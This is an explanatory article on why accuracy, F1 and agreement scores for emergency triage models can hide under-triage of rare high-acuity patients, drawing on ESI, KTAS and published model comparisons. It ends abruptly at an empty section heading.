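# Do accuracy figures for emergency triage models say anything about patient safety? Class imbalance, under-triage and evaluation before deployment

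## How triage levels work and how a triage model is scored

Triage is the quick sorting of patients as they arrive at an emergency department, so that those in most immediate need get care first. Usually a nurse asks what is wrong, looks at the patient's breathing, skin and alertness, measures vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, and assigns an acuity level, all within a few minutes. The acuity level is the urgency category that decides who goes next when there are more patients than beds. Researchers now build software that proposes this level, and they tend to summarize its performance in a single figure, such as accuracy or a related score called F1. Whether that figure reflects patient safety depends on which patients the software gets wrong.

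### Five levels of urgency

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts emergency patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the idea in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the index. To assign a level, the nurse works through four questions in a fixed order.

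The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. A patient who does, such as someone who has stopped breathing, is level 1. Otherwise, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, meaning that the patient could easily deteriorate, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. Chest pain that may be a heart attack is a typical level 2, and so is a fever in someone on chemotherapy.

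Once the nurse has ruled out levels 1 and 2, which depend on how much danger the patient is in, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need before a clinician can decide where they go next. Two or more kinds make level 3, one kind makes level 4, and none makes level 5. A blood count and a urine test are one resource, because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets, splints and repeat prescriptions do not count as resources. An otherwise healthy three-year-old with earache is therefore a level 5, and a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen, who will need blood tests, fluids and a scan, is a level 3.

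Last, the nurse checks vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse consider moving the patient up to level 2. One of the handbook's cases is a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. The resources she is expected to need put her at level 3, but her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure 92/50, which could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so she moves up to level 2. Another woman with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal.

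Levels 2 and 3 are one level apart, as are levels 3 and 4, but the line between 2 and 3 separates patients by danger, while the line between 3 and 4 separates them by how many kinds of test and treatment they will need. The handbook warns that the levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them, and that averaging them is not meaningful. The same caution applies to any score that treats all one-level mistakes as equal.

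Some other scales tie waiting times or fees to the triage level. Under the Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, the nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts by symptom, such as "shortness of breath", and works down it until a warning sign applies. Each category has a maximum wait for a physician, which *Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients* lists as 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. The ESI sets no waiting times. South Korea adapted the Canadian scale into the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale (KTAS) and has used it nationwide since 2016. The KTAS level affects the bill as well as the wait, because levels 1 to 3 count as emergencies for the treatment fee and levels 4 and 5 do not (Moon, Shim and colleagues, 2019, *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*).

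### How few patients are at the top

Very few emergency department patients are in immediate danger. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) covers 135,470 adult visits to US emergency departments from 2007 to 2015. The data came from the *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, a sample that the CDC, the US public-health agency, collects each year. The 2022 survey has a similar distribution of triage levels. The last column below recalculates the 2022 shares using only visits with a recorded level, which leaves out about a third of all visits.

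| Acuity level | Visits, Raita and colleagues | Share | Share in 2022, CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,628 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 16,908 | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 65,917 | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 41,007 | 30.3% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 9,010 | 6.7% | 2.8% |

Half of all patients are level 3, and about one in seven are high-acuity (level 1 or 2). These figures are slightly imprecise because about 7% of the departments in the older survey used another scale, and the survey's staff converted their levels to a five-level scale. The pattern is too strong for that to matter much.

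Class imbalance means that some acuity levels have far more patients than others. Its severity depends on who comes in. In 2022, level 1 accounted for 1.8% of US visits by people aged 65 and over and 0.2% of visits by children under 15. A test on 1,000 ordinary children's visits might therefore include two level 1 patients, and a model could miss both with little effect on a score that counts every patient equally.

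### What goes into a model and what comes out

A triage model uses roughly the same information as the triage nurse. Raita and colleagues used age, sex, whether the patient came by ambulance, six vital signs, the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit) and existing illnesses. Some models also use the nurse's free-text note, which can include details that the form's fields don't capture.

The output depends on the kind of software. A trained classifier is a statistical model that its developers fit to many thousands of past visits for which they know the answer. Given a new patient, it computes a probability for each possible answer, perhaps 3% for level 1, 30% for level 2, 55% for level 3 and 12% for the rest. By default it outputs the most probable level, here level 3, but the other probabilities remain available, and a hospital may well decide to see the patient sooner because of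 the 30% chance of level 2. Some classifiers predict outcomes instead of levels. Those of Raita and colleagues estimated the probability that a patient would go straight to intensive care or die in hospital.

A language model, by contrast, produces text in response to text. The tester describes the case in words, asks for a level from 1 to 5 and normally gets a single level with no probability attached. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude on 2,000 real emergency cases, without first training them on triage records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since superseded, matched the recorded ESI level in 62.2% of cases from personal details and symptoms alone. Adding vital signs to the prompt raised that to 64.4%, a smaller gain than one might expect given how much weight the ESI puts on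 them.

Developers can also train a language model further on past triage visits. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* before comparing the model with a classifier on 14,832 visits to a Korean children's emergency department. Unlike a classifier, a language model can give a written reply that contains no valid level. In their test, this happened in 2.3% of cases before the extra training and 0.01% after it. Anyone reporting a score has to state how they handled such replies, because leaving them out without saying so can make the model look better than it is.

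### Reading a confusion matrix

To score a model of either kind, the tester needs a reference label for each patient, which is the acuity level the test treats as correct. This is often the level a nurse recorded at the time. The tester then counts patients in a confusion matrix, a table with the reference labels in the rows and the assigned levels in the columns. The invented example below shows 100 patients on a three-level scale, where level 1 is the most urgent.

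| Reference label | Assigned level 1 | Assigned level 2 | Assigned level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 51 | 6 | 60 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 61 | 31 | 100 |

**Accuracy** is the share of patients whose assigned level equals the reference label. These patients are on the diagonal and total 5 + 51 + 24 = 80, so accuracy is 80%. Gaber and colleagues also reported a "range accuracy", in which an answer one level too urgent counts as correct. This raised the 64.4% above to 82.4%, and it would raise the invented model's score from 80% to 89%.

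**Recall** is the percentage of patients belonging in a level whom the model put there, calculated separately for each level. Ten patients belong in level 1 and the model put five of them there, so recall for level 1 is 50%. For level 2 it is 51 of 60, or 85%, and for level 3 it is 24 of 30, or 80%. Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity".

**Precision** for a triage level is the share of patients the model assigned to that level who belonged there. For a nurse, this is how often an alarm turns out to be real. The model gave level 1 to eight patients and was right about five, so its precision for level 1 is 62.5%.

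**F1** combines the two into one number per level:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For level 1, F1 is 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 / 1.125, or about 0.56. Levels 2 and 3 score about 0.84 and 0.79. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging every patient, which gives perfect recall but very low precision. To summarize the whole scale in one figure, papers often report the plain average over the levels, called macro-F1, which here is 0.73.

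**Under-triage** means assigning a less urgent level than the reference label. In this layout, those patients are to the right of the diagonal: 4 + 1 + 6 = 11. **Over-triage** means assigning a more urgent level, and those patients are to the left: 3 + 0 + 6 = 9. The under-triage rate is 11% among all patients and 50% among level 1 patients. Published rates use different denominators.

A table from a real study can be read the same way, but its layout may differ. Moon and colleagues had three emergency nurses with 12 to 18 years' experience review 1,267 adult records from two Korean departments and decide the right KTAS level for each. Their table has the original nurses' levels in the rows and the experts' levels in the columns, so under-triage lies below the diagonal, and a reader who assumes the usual layout will confuse under-triage with over-triage. The original nurses agreed with the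 experts on 1,081 patients, or 85.3%, with 131 cases of under-triage and 55 of over-triage. The experts assigned 26 patients to level 1. The original nurses had assigned only 15 of these to level 1, a recall of 58%, despite the overall agreement of 85%. They had assigned the other 11 to level 2, the smallest possible error for a level 1 patient, but neither percentage shows how large the errors were.

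### Why the two errors do different harm

Under-triage costs the patient time. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, tried to measure how much, using 5,929 adults at 21 Californian emergency departments who turned out to have one of three dangerous conditions. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, doctors ordered a scan after about 46 minutes for the under-triaged and 37 for the correctly triaged. The under-triaged spent 64 minutes longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. That matters, since earlier studies put the death rate for tears close to the heart at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin. For bleeding around the brain, the order for blood-pressure medication came 33 minutes later, though the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later.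 (The paper's abstract has the medication delays for these two conditions the wrong way round.)

Heart attack patients were barely delayed, with differences of less than a minute. All 21 departments had a protocol under which nurses quickly record the heart's electrical activity in anyone who might be having a heart attack, so a wrong triage level did little harm. The harm from under-triage therefore depends partly on what other safeguards the department has. In the other two groups, some of the delay probably comes from the disease being hard to spot, even though Sax and colleagues adjusted for vital signs and main complaint. Patients who look well are both easier to under-triage and harder to diagnose.

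Over-triage mostly harms other patients. The over-triaged patient gets a bed and a doctor sooner, while others wait longer. In a crowded department, as *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* points out, those others may include children who are truly unwell. One such error rarely matters, but hundreds of them make the levels less useful. A rule that gave every patient level 1 would never under-triage anyone, but the department would be back to treating people in order of arrival.

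Trauma systems accept far more over-triage than under-triage. Gaber and colleagues cite goals of at most 5% under-triage and up to 35% over-triage. These goals concern injured patients, so they do not apply directly to a five-level scale for everyone who walks in, but they give a rough sense of how to weigh the two errors. By that standard, the invented model has the wrong balance because it under-triages more often than it over-triages, and its 80% accuracy does not show this.

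## What accuracy, F1 and agreement scores can and cannot reveal

Most of the numbers worked through below come from Lee and colleagues. Their test set is a random sample of 14,832 visits from 74,170 made in Korea between January 2020 and April 2025. The reference label is the KTAS level the triage nurse recorded, so a model scores well by agreeing with the nurse.

One of the two models is XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were only the form fields, such as age, vital signs and main complaint, and the researchers gave the rare levels extra weight in training. The other is a version of Qwen3-8B, a publicly downloadable language model with 8 billion parameters. Its inputs were the form fields plus the nurse's free-text note. Lee and colleagues trained it further with a reward that was highest for the exact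 level and dropped more for under-triage than for over-triage. They also scored a rule that gives every child level 3, the most common level.

The table compares the three. The weighted F1 scores and the constant rule's balanced accuracy are calculated from the published per-level figures, and Lee and colleagues report the rest.

| Score | "Level 3 for everyone" | XGBoost | Fine-tuned language model |
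|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.03% | 69.40% | 58.60% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.280 | 0.697 | 0.570 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.200 | 0.628 | 0.402 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.124 | 0.618 | 0.417 |
| Within one level | 92.99% | 95.33% | 97.13% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.000 | 0.651 | 0.535 |

XGBoost did best on every score except one, mostly by a wide margin. Yet it sent more high-acuity children to levels 4 and 5 than the language model did. The scores may not reflect this because of how their formulas treat rare levels and the direction of an error.

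### Accuracy as a sum over levels

The number of correctly placed patients at a level is the number who belong there times the recall for that level. Add these up, divide by all patients, and accuracy turns out to be a weighted average of the recalls:

accuracy = sum over levels of (share of patients at the level × recall at the level)

| Level | Share of patients | XGBoost recall | Points of accuracy | Language model recall | Points of accuracy |
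|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 52.2% | 0.9 | 38.2% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 62.2% | 5.9 | 28.1% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 45.0% | 69.2% | 31.2 | 71.1% | 32.0 |
| 4 | 38.4% | 74.0% | 28.4 | 60.0% | 23.0 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 56.7% | 3.0 | 3.7% | 0.2 |

Levels 3 and 4 account for about 60 of the 69 percentage points in XGBoost's accuracy. XGBoost recognized 131 of the 251 level 1 children. If it had recognized none of them, its accuracy would have fallen by 0.9 points, from 69.4% to 68.5%. That is little more than the margin of sampling error, since Lee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 68.7% to 70.1%.

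It is possible to work out exactly how much an accuracy figure guarantees about a small group. Let p be the group's share of all patients, r the recall within the group (the share of its members who got their exact level), and s the share of everyone else whom the model placed correctly. Then

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × s

The worst case for the group is that the model places everyone outside it correctly, so that s = 1 and all the errors fall inside. Setting s to 1 and solving for r gives a lower bound:

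r ≥ (accuracy − (1 − p)) / p, or zero if that is negative

In Lee and colleagues' test set, 1,669 children are high-acuity, so their share, p, is 11.25%. A model with 90% accuracy on this set must have a high-acuity recall of at least (0.90 − 0.8875) / 0.1125, or about 11%. XGBoost's accuracy of 69.4% is compatible with a recall of zero. A model that classified every level 3, 4 and 5 child correctly and every level 1 and 2 child incorrectly would have an accuracy of 88.7%, 19 points higher than XGBoost's.

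The real models did better than these worst cases. XGBoost gave the exact level to about 61% of high-acuity children, and the language model to about 30%. Readers can only learn this from the per-level recalls, because the models could have had the same accuracy, 69.4% and 58.6%, with far lower recall for these children.

### Averages that give rare levels more weight

**Weighted F1** replaces each level's recall with its F1 and keeps the weights:

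weighted F1 = sum over levels of (share of patients at the level × F1 at the level)

Papers often offer weighted F1 as the remedy for class imbalance. It includes precision, so false alarms lower a model's score, but it weights each level by its share of cases, as accuracy does, and level 1 still carries 1.7% of the total. If XGBoost's F1 for level 1 fell from 0.575 to zero, its weighted F1 would drop by about 0.01.

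*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) checks common scores for five properties, one of which is that an additional wrong answer should never raise the score. Weighted F1 lacks this property. If a test set holds one level 1 patient, correctly placed, and 99 level 3 patients whom the model sends to level 4, weighted F1 is 0.010. Adding a second level 1 patient whom the model also sends to level 4 raises the score to 0.013. The example is extreme, but Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and there doesn't seem to be one for triage either.

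**Balanced accuracy**, which Opitz calls macro recall, drops the weights:

balanced accuracy = (recall at level 1 + … + recall at level 5) / 5

Balanced accuracy is the chance that the model is right about a patient drawn at random from a randomly chosen level. Every level therefore counts equally, and if XGBoost missed every level 1 patient, its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.628 to 0.524. Of the scores Opitz examined, only balanced accuracy and its close variants pass all five checks on unadjusted data. One check is that the score stays the same when the mix of patients changes but the recall for each level doesn't, which helps when applying a result from one hospital to another. Another is that the score has a known baseline, since any rule that ignores the patient scores one divided by the number of levels, here 0.2.

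Balanced accuracy rests on an odd assumption about harm, though. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that it weights each error in inverse proportion to how common the patient's true level is. In the Korean data, an error on a level 1 child therefore counts about 27 times as much as an error on a level 3 child, which may not be far from what a clinician would want. But an error on a level 5 child counts 1.8 times as much as an error on a level 2 child, only because fewer level 5 children came in. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the general point that class imbalance is a property of the population, while how serious an error is depends on the decision, so the two need not be proportional.

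**Macro-F1**, the plain average of the five F1 scores, is probably the most common headline score after accuracy. The loss of level 1 would also lower it, from 0.618 to about 0.50. Its weakness is again level 5, which accounts for 43% of the 0.201 gap between the two models. The language model's F1 at that level is 0.069, against XGBoost's 0.503, because it put most level 5 children in level 4. This over-triage by one level among the least urgent children lowers the model's macro-F1 almost four times as much as its weaker results at level 1.

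Two different formulas are also called macro-F1. Some researchers average the F1 scores for each level, as Lee and colleagues did. Others average precision and recall over the levels and then combine the two averages. Opitz reports that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. The second formula would give XGBoost 0.622, almost the same score as before, but would raise the language model's score from 0.417 to 0.462. Anyone comparing macro-F1 between papers needs to know which formula each one used, and often can't find out. Of 42 overview papers for language-processing competitions that Opitz looked at, fewer than a quarter gave a formula, and about three quarters gave no reason for their choice of score beyond custom.

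A less common variant is the geometric mean of the five recalls, which is the fifth root of their product. XGBoost scores 0.62 and the language model 0.28. A model with zero recall at any level scores zero overall. This is useful for detecting models that identify no level 1 patients, but a model that identifies no level 5 patients gets the same score.

F1 causes a further problem when developers use it to tune a model. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two groups of patients that were always equally easy to tell apart, and shrank the rare group from 30% to 1% of 100,000 cases. At each step they chose the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which a case counts as belonging to the rare group, that gave the best score. With a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision, the tuned classifier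 caught 87% of the rare group when it made up 30% of cases, but only 43% when it made up 1%. With a version that favours precision, the share fell from 61% to 18%. They prove a similar result for Cohen's kappa. Level 1 makes up 1.7% of the Korean data, near the low end of that range, so a developer who picks thresholds by F1 may unintentionally make the model miss more level 1 patients.

### Credit for near misses

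Every score so far counts sending a level 1 patient to level 2 as the same mistake as sending one to level 5. Two common scores take the order of the triage levels into account.

**Within-one-level agreement** is the share of patients whose assigned level is at most one away from the reference label. The models score 95.33% and 97.13%, but giving every child level 3 would score 92.99%, because only the 1,040 children at levels 1 and 5 are more than one level away. On this measure, XGBoost beats that constant rule by only 2.3 points, and the language model before its extra training, at 86.08%, did worse than the rule.

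The score also counts every one-level error as correct. A level 2 child whom the model places in level 3 counts as a success, though the line between those levels separates patients in danger from the rest. So does a level 3 child placed in level 4, though on the Korean scale that line separates emergencies from non-emergencies. The language model scores better here because it makes few large errors, which is useful to know, but the score doesn't distinguish its many small errors from correct answers.

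**Quadratic weighted kappa** is more careful. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance alone would produce, and for scales with an order, as *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* explains, researchers use weighted versions in which larger disagreements cost more. The formula, which *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) sets out for the marking of exams, is

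kappa = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E), with w = (u − v)² / (L − 1)²

The sums run over all cells of the confusion matrix. O is the observed number of patients with reference label u and assigned level v. E is the number expected in that cell if the model assigned the same number of patients to each level, but at random. L is the number of levels. On a five-level scale, an error of one level has a weight of 1/16, two levels 4/16, three levels 9/16, and four levels 1. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the constant rule gives 0.

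The published precision and recall figures allow a rough estimate of how kappa responds to particular errors. XGBoost correctly identified 131 level 1 children. If it had sent them all to level 2 instead, kappa would fall from 0.651 to about 0.64. If it had sent them all to level 5, kappa would fall to about 0.53, which is also the language model's score. If it had kept those children at level 1 but sent 131 correctly placed level 5 children there too, kappa would fall to about 0.55. Kappa therefore depends strongly on the size of an error but hardly on its direction, even though sending level 1 children to level 5 leaves critically ill children in the waiting room, while the reverse error ties up staff with children who could go home.

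Because kappa corrects for chance, it can rise when a model makes more errors. If the test set had another 100 level 1 children and XGBoost under-triaged all of them to level 2, its quadratic kappa would rise to about 0.66. The extra children widen the spread of reference labels, so random assignment would do worse, and assigning level 2 to a level 1 child is a small error by comparison. Opitz proves that additional errors can raise ordinary kappa too. The correction also lowers the language model's kappa, because the model put over half of all children in level 3. Clustering in the middle reduces the disagreement expected by chance, so the observed disagreement is large in comparison.

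Well before anyone scored a language model, triage researchers found that high agreement scores can hide serious errors by nurses. Bergs, Verelst and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital*, trained nurses in the ESI and tested them on written cases. Quadratic weighted kappa against the official answers was 0.92, which most readers would call excellent, but the nurses had misclassified 37.8% of the level 2 cases, and 99.2% of those errors were under-triage. Kappa was 0.84 with linear weights, which penalize errors in proportion to their distance from the correct level, and 0.72 with no partial credit. Bergs and colleagues concluded that the "good" agreement had masked clinically significant errors.

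They also tried weights made for triage, which gave 0.79. Van der Wulp and van Stel had already reported, in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, that reliability scores fall when the weights reflect how serious the mistriage is. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, gives two causes for the inflation. Weighted kappa puts very little weight on one-level disagreements, and the extreme levels, where a large disagreement could occur, hold so few patients that they barely affect the result.

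This matters because people judge kappa by rules of thumb. Moon and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.83 between Korean triage nurses and experts and called it excellent, which on their scale means 0.75 or above. The models' kappas of 0.651 and 0.535 are clearly lower, but they were measured on children instead of adults and against a different kind of reference label. A model with a kappa of 0.83 could still miss two in five level 1 patients, as those nurses did.

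### Two models with identical scores

Accuracy, F1 and agreement scores can fail to distinguish under-triage from over-triage because of how they are calculated. In an invented example, two models each sort the same 100 patients on a three-level scale.

| Reference label | Model A: level 1 | level 2 | level 3 | Model B: level 1 | level 2 | level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (10 patients) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
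| Level 2 (60 patients) | 0 | 55 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 0 |
| Level 3 (30 patients) | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

Models A and B both have an accuracy of 85%, a weighted F1 of 0.85, a balanced accuracy of 0.75, a macro-F1 of 0.75, within-one-level agreement of 95% and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.58. Their precision and recall are also the same at every level. Both miss half of the level 1 patients, but Model A puts the missed patients in level 2, where they are next in line, while Model B puts them in level 3 with the least urgent.

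Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the F1 scores are the same for both models because they depend only on the diagonal of the confusion matrix and on the row and column totals, which are the same for both. Within-one-level agreement and quadratic weighted kappa also depend on the distance from the diagonal, but they match too because (u − v)² is the same whether the assigned level is too high or too low.

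The mean signed error, assigned level minus reference label, shows the direction in which a model errs on average, which none of the headline scores show. The exam-marking study uses it to detect graders who are too generous or too strict. Calculated from the published figures, it is about +0.02 for XGBoost and about −0.12 for the language model. The language model therefore assigns more urgent levels than the reference on average, which fits the reward that Lee and colleagues trained it with. But averaging triage levels is dubious, and errors in opposite directions cancel, so models A and B both have a mean signed error of exactly zero.

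### Proper measures and the case against F1

Van Calster and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when errors in both directions are equally visible. They call a measure *proper* if, on average, no model can score better than one whose predicted probabilities are exactly right. With an improper measure, a model whose probabilities are wrong can score better than that, so a tester may pick the worse of two models.

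Van Calster and colleagues simulated a condition that 30% of people have and that clinicians want to treat whenever its probability is at least 10%. At that threshold, clinicians would accept nine false alarms for each true case. Across 2,000 simulated datasets, a model that used the true probabilities had an average accuracy of 40.8% and an F1 of 0.50. The researchers then distorted the probabilities, dividing those below 30% by ten and raising the others close to 1. The distorted model no longer flagged anyone whose true risk was between 10% and 30%, although the clinicians wanted to treat these people. Its accuracy was 67.8% and its F1 was 0.56, both higher than the scores of the model that used the true probabilities.

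Something similar happened with real patients when ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, was tested on 894 women. It underestimated the risks, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities and kept the recommended threshold of 10%, the model missed about 7 of the 434 cancers instead of 20. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, because the corrected model also flagged many more benign tumours. It is debatable whether finding 13 more cancers is worth about 100 more false alarms. The two versions were roughly equal on the clinical-utility measure that Van Calster and colleagues prefer, but the corrected one was clearly worse on accuracy and F1.

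*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) rates 32 measures on whether they are proper and whether they have a clear purpose, meaning that they either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the costs of errors as decision analysis requires. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa are also improper at most thresholds that a clinician would choose, but they have a clear purpose because they describe only statistical performance.

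F1 fails the second test because it leaves out the true negatives, the patients whom the model correctly kept out of a category. For level 1 in the Korean data, these are well over 14,000 children. Leaving them out is a judgment about what matters, and no one has justified it by reference to patients. Ferrer also objects that when two systems' errors are equally bad in total, F1 favours the system that puts more patients in the target category, whether or not they belong there. She sees no reason to reward that. If missed cases are worse than false alarms, she argues, the tester should say how much worse and weight them accordingly.

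Van Calster and colleagues worked with yes-or-no outcomes and only expect their principles to carry over to ordered levels. Extending the principles to macro-F1 seems a small step, since it averages five F1 scores, each computed for a yes-or-no outcome (level 1 or not, level 2 or not, and so on). Properness is harder to apply to a language model that returns a level without a probability, but the objection that F1 ignores true negatives still holds.

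Opitz is more tolerant of F1. He thinks that no perfect score exists, that macro-F1 can suit a tester who wants good results both overall and at each level, and that the main fault is choosing a score without a reason. He recommends reporting accuracy together with balanced accuracy and, where there are few categories, the recall for each one. Five triage levels are few enough that a report should always include their recalls. He and Van Calster's group disagree about whether reports should include F1 at all, and for a model that will decide who waits, Van Calster and colleagues have the better argument. A score that includes unstated assumptions about harm is worse than one with none, because readers tend to mistake it for a measure of safety.

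### When a headline score does constrain safety

A high enough accuracy score is still useful because it guarantees a minimum recall, even when a vendor won't share the confusion matrix. At 99% accuracy on the Korean test set, a model could have made at most 148 errors, so even if every error fell on a high-acuity child, it would have placed 91% of those children correctly. At 95% accuracy, the minimum is 56%. The requirement is much stricter for level 1 alone because the group is so small. Accuracy must exceed 98.3% to guarantee any recall for that group, and at 99% the minimum is still only 41%.

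Macro scores are good at exposing a level that a model neglects. The language model's accuracy of 58.6% is well above the constant rule's 45%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.417, and the per-level figures show that it recognized only 29 of 789 level 5 children and 28% of those at level 2. Macro scores also expose models that have collapsed into giving the most common answer. The constant rule is more accurate than the untrained language model, at 45% against 35%, but its macro-F1 is half as high and its kappa is zero.

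The ranking by headline score was partly informative in this test. XGBoost had the better accuracy and macro-F1, and it also gave the exact level to twice as large a share of high-acuity children. When it was wrong about these children, however, it was more often very wrong.

Triage models don't get near 99% accuracy, and it isn't clear that they could. In Moon and colleagues' study, nurses agreed with experts on 85.3% of patients. If nurses' labels contain that much error, a model could match 99% of them only by reproducing the nurses' mistakes.

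## Choosing the reference label and the way the model is asked

Reproducing a nurse's mistakes raises a model's score only when the tester uses the nurse's triage level as the reference label. With a different label, the same answers can give a very different under-triage rate. The rate also depends on how the tester asks the question, because a language model often conveys a different urgency for the same patient when it has to pick a level than when it can answer in its own words.

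### The level the nurse recorded

Every visit already has a triage label from a nurse who saw the patient and had only the information available on arrival. This is how Lee and colleagues could test on so many visits. But the labels are wrong for patients whom the nurse under-triaged.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 belong in level 2 and 900 in level 3. The nurse recognizes 80 of the 100 and puts the other 20 in level 3. Model A always copies the nurse. Model B also copies the nurse, but moves 15 of the 20 missed patients up to level 2.

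| Reference label | Model | Accuracy | Level 2 patients under-triaged | Level 3 patients over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's level | A | 100% | 0 of 80 | 0 of 920 |
| Nurse's level | B | 98.5% | 0 of 80 | 15 of 920 |
| Correct level | A | 98.0% | 20 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Correct level | B | 99.5% | 5 of 100 | 0 of 900 |

Model A scores perfectly against the nurse's labels, while the 15 missed patients that Model B caught count as over-triage. Those labels leave all 20 patients the nurse missed out of the high-acuity group, so even a separate under-triage rate for that group cannot include them. The Korean test has the same problem. Its 1,669 high-acuity children are the ones the nurses recognized, and any child they missed is among the other 13,163.

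### An expert panel's level

Finding what the nurses missed requires reviewing the records. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used such a review to test KATE, a triage classifier from the company Mednition. Like the classifier in the Korean study, KATE is an XGBoost model, but it also extracts medical terms from the nurse's free text. Most earlier models were trained to predict outcomes such as death or intensive care, so KATE is an early example of a model that researchers scored against expert-reviewed triage levels.

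The researchers drew 800 visits at random from two American hospitals and hid the nurse's triage level. Three clinicians independently read each record, using only the information from triage, and assigned an ESI level. When they disagreed, they discussed the case with the ESI handbook at hand. They dropped 71 records, mostly because the notes were too thin to judge, leaving 729.

| | KATE | Triage nurses | The three clinicians, average |
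|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 59.8% | 75.3% |
| Under-triage, all 729 patients | 9.7% | 19.8% | 11.8% |
| Under-triage, 145 level 2 patients | 20.0% | 57.9% | 23.3% |
| Over-triage, all 729 patients | 14.4% | 20.4% | 12.9% |

The nurses had placed 84 of the 145 level 2 patients at level 3 or below. If the nurses' levels had been the reference, a model that sent those 84 patients to wait would have been scored as correct. These nurses missed a much larger share of patients than the invented nurse above, who missed one in five.

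(The paper's abstract gives KATE's accuracy on level 2 patients as 93.2% higher than the nurses'. That is a ratio, 80.0% against 41.4%, and a hurried reader could take it for an accuracy of 93.2%.)

Outcomes offer a rough check on the panel's labels. The hospitals admitted 86 of the 729 patients, and the experts had put 53 of them in level 1 or 2, KATE 52 and the nurses only 31. So the panel's labels track serious illness better than the nurses' levels did, but the experts also gave level 1 or 2 to more of the 613 patients who went home, 89 against the nurses' 51.

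There are reasons to discount KATE's lead over the nurses. Mednition paid for the study, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors. The reference labels also aren't independent of the model. Before the test, the study's clinicians reviewed 19,652 training records on which an earlier version of KATE had disagreed with the nurse, and they changed the triage level in 11,682 of them. The same clinical team seems to have set the levels for the 729 test records. KATE, unlike the nurses, had therefore been trained on this team's reading of the handbook.

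The researchers also tested a version trained on the original nurse labels, without that review. It gave the right level to 68.3% of level 2 patients, against 80.0% after the relabelling. This was still far above the nurses' own 41.4%. One explanation is that a classifier learns what nurses usually do with a kind of patient, so individual nurses' errors largely cancel out over 147,000 visits. KATE's developers had also built in the handbook's list of high-risk presentations, which probably helped. A model trained on nurse labels can therefore be more accurate than the nurses, but a test that uses the same labels can't show it.

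The panel's level is not necessarily correct either. The three clinicians' first judgments matched their final consensus only 75.3% of the time, so they must have changed their minds, or given way, on about a quarter of them. They worked from notes, without seeing the patients. They also removed 19 records because they could not agree on a level, but a hospital still has to triage patients like these.

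Only five of the 729 patients were level 1, the most urgent level. KATE recognized three of them and the nurses none, but the 95% confidence interval for KATE ran from 20% to 100%. The 167 children included no level 1 patients and only 14 at level 2, of whom KATE and the nurses each placed four correctly. The study does not support using KATE in a children's department, and Ivanov and colleagues say they had too few critically ill children to judge.

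Some researchers have since replaced the panel's judgment with outcomes, which they can extract by computer from millions of records. Others have kept the panel but made it larger and recorded its disagreements instead of resolving them through discussion.

### What happened to the patient

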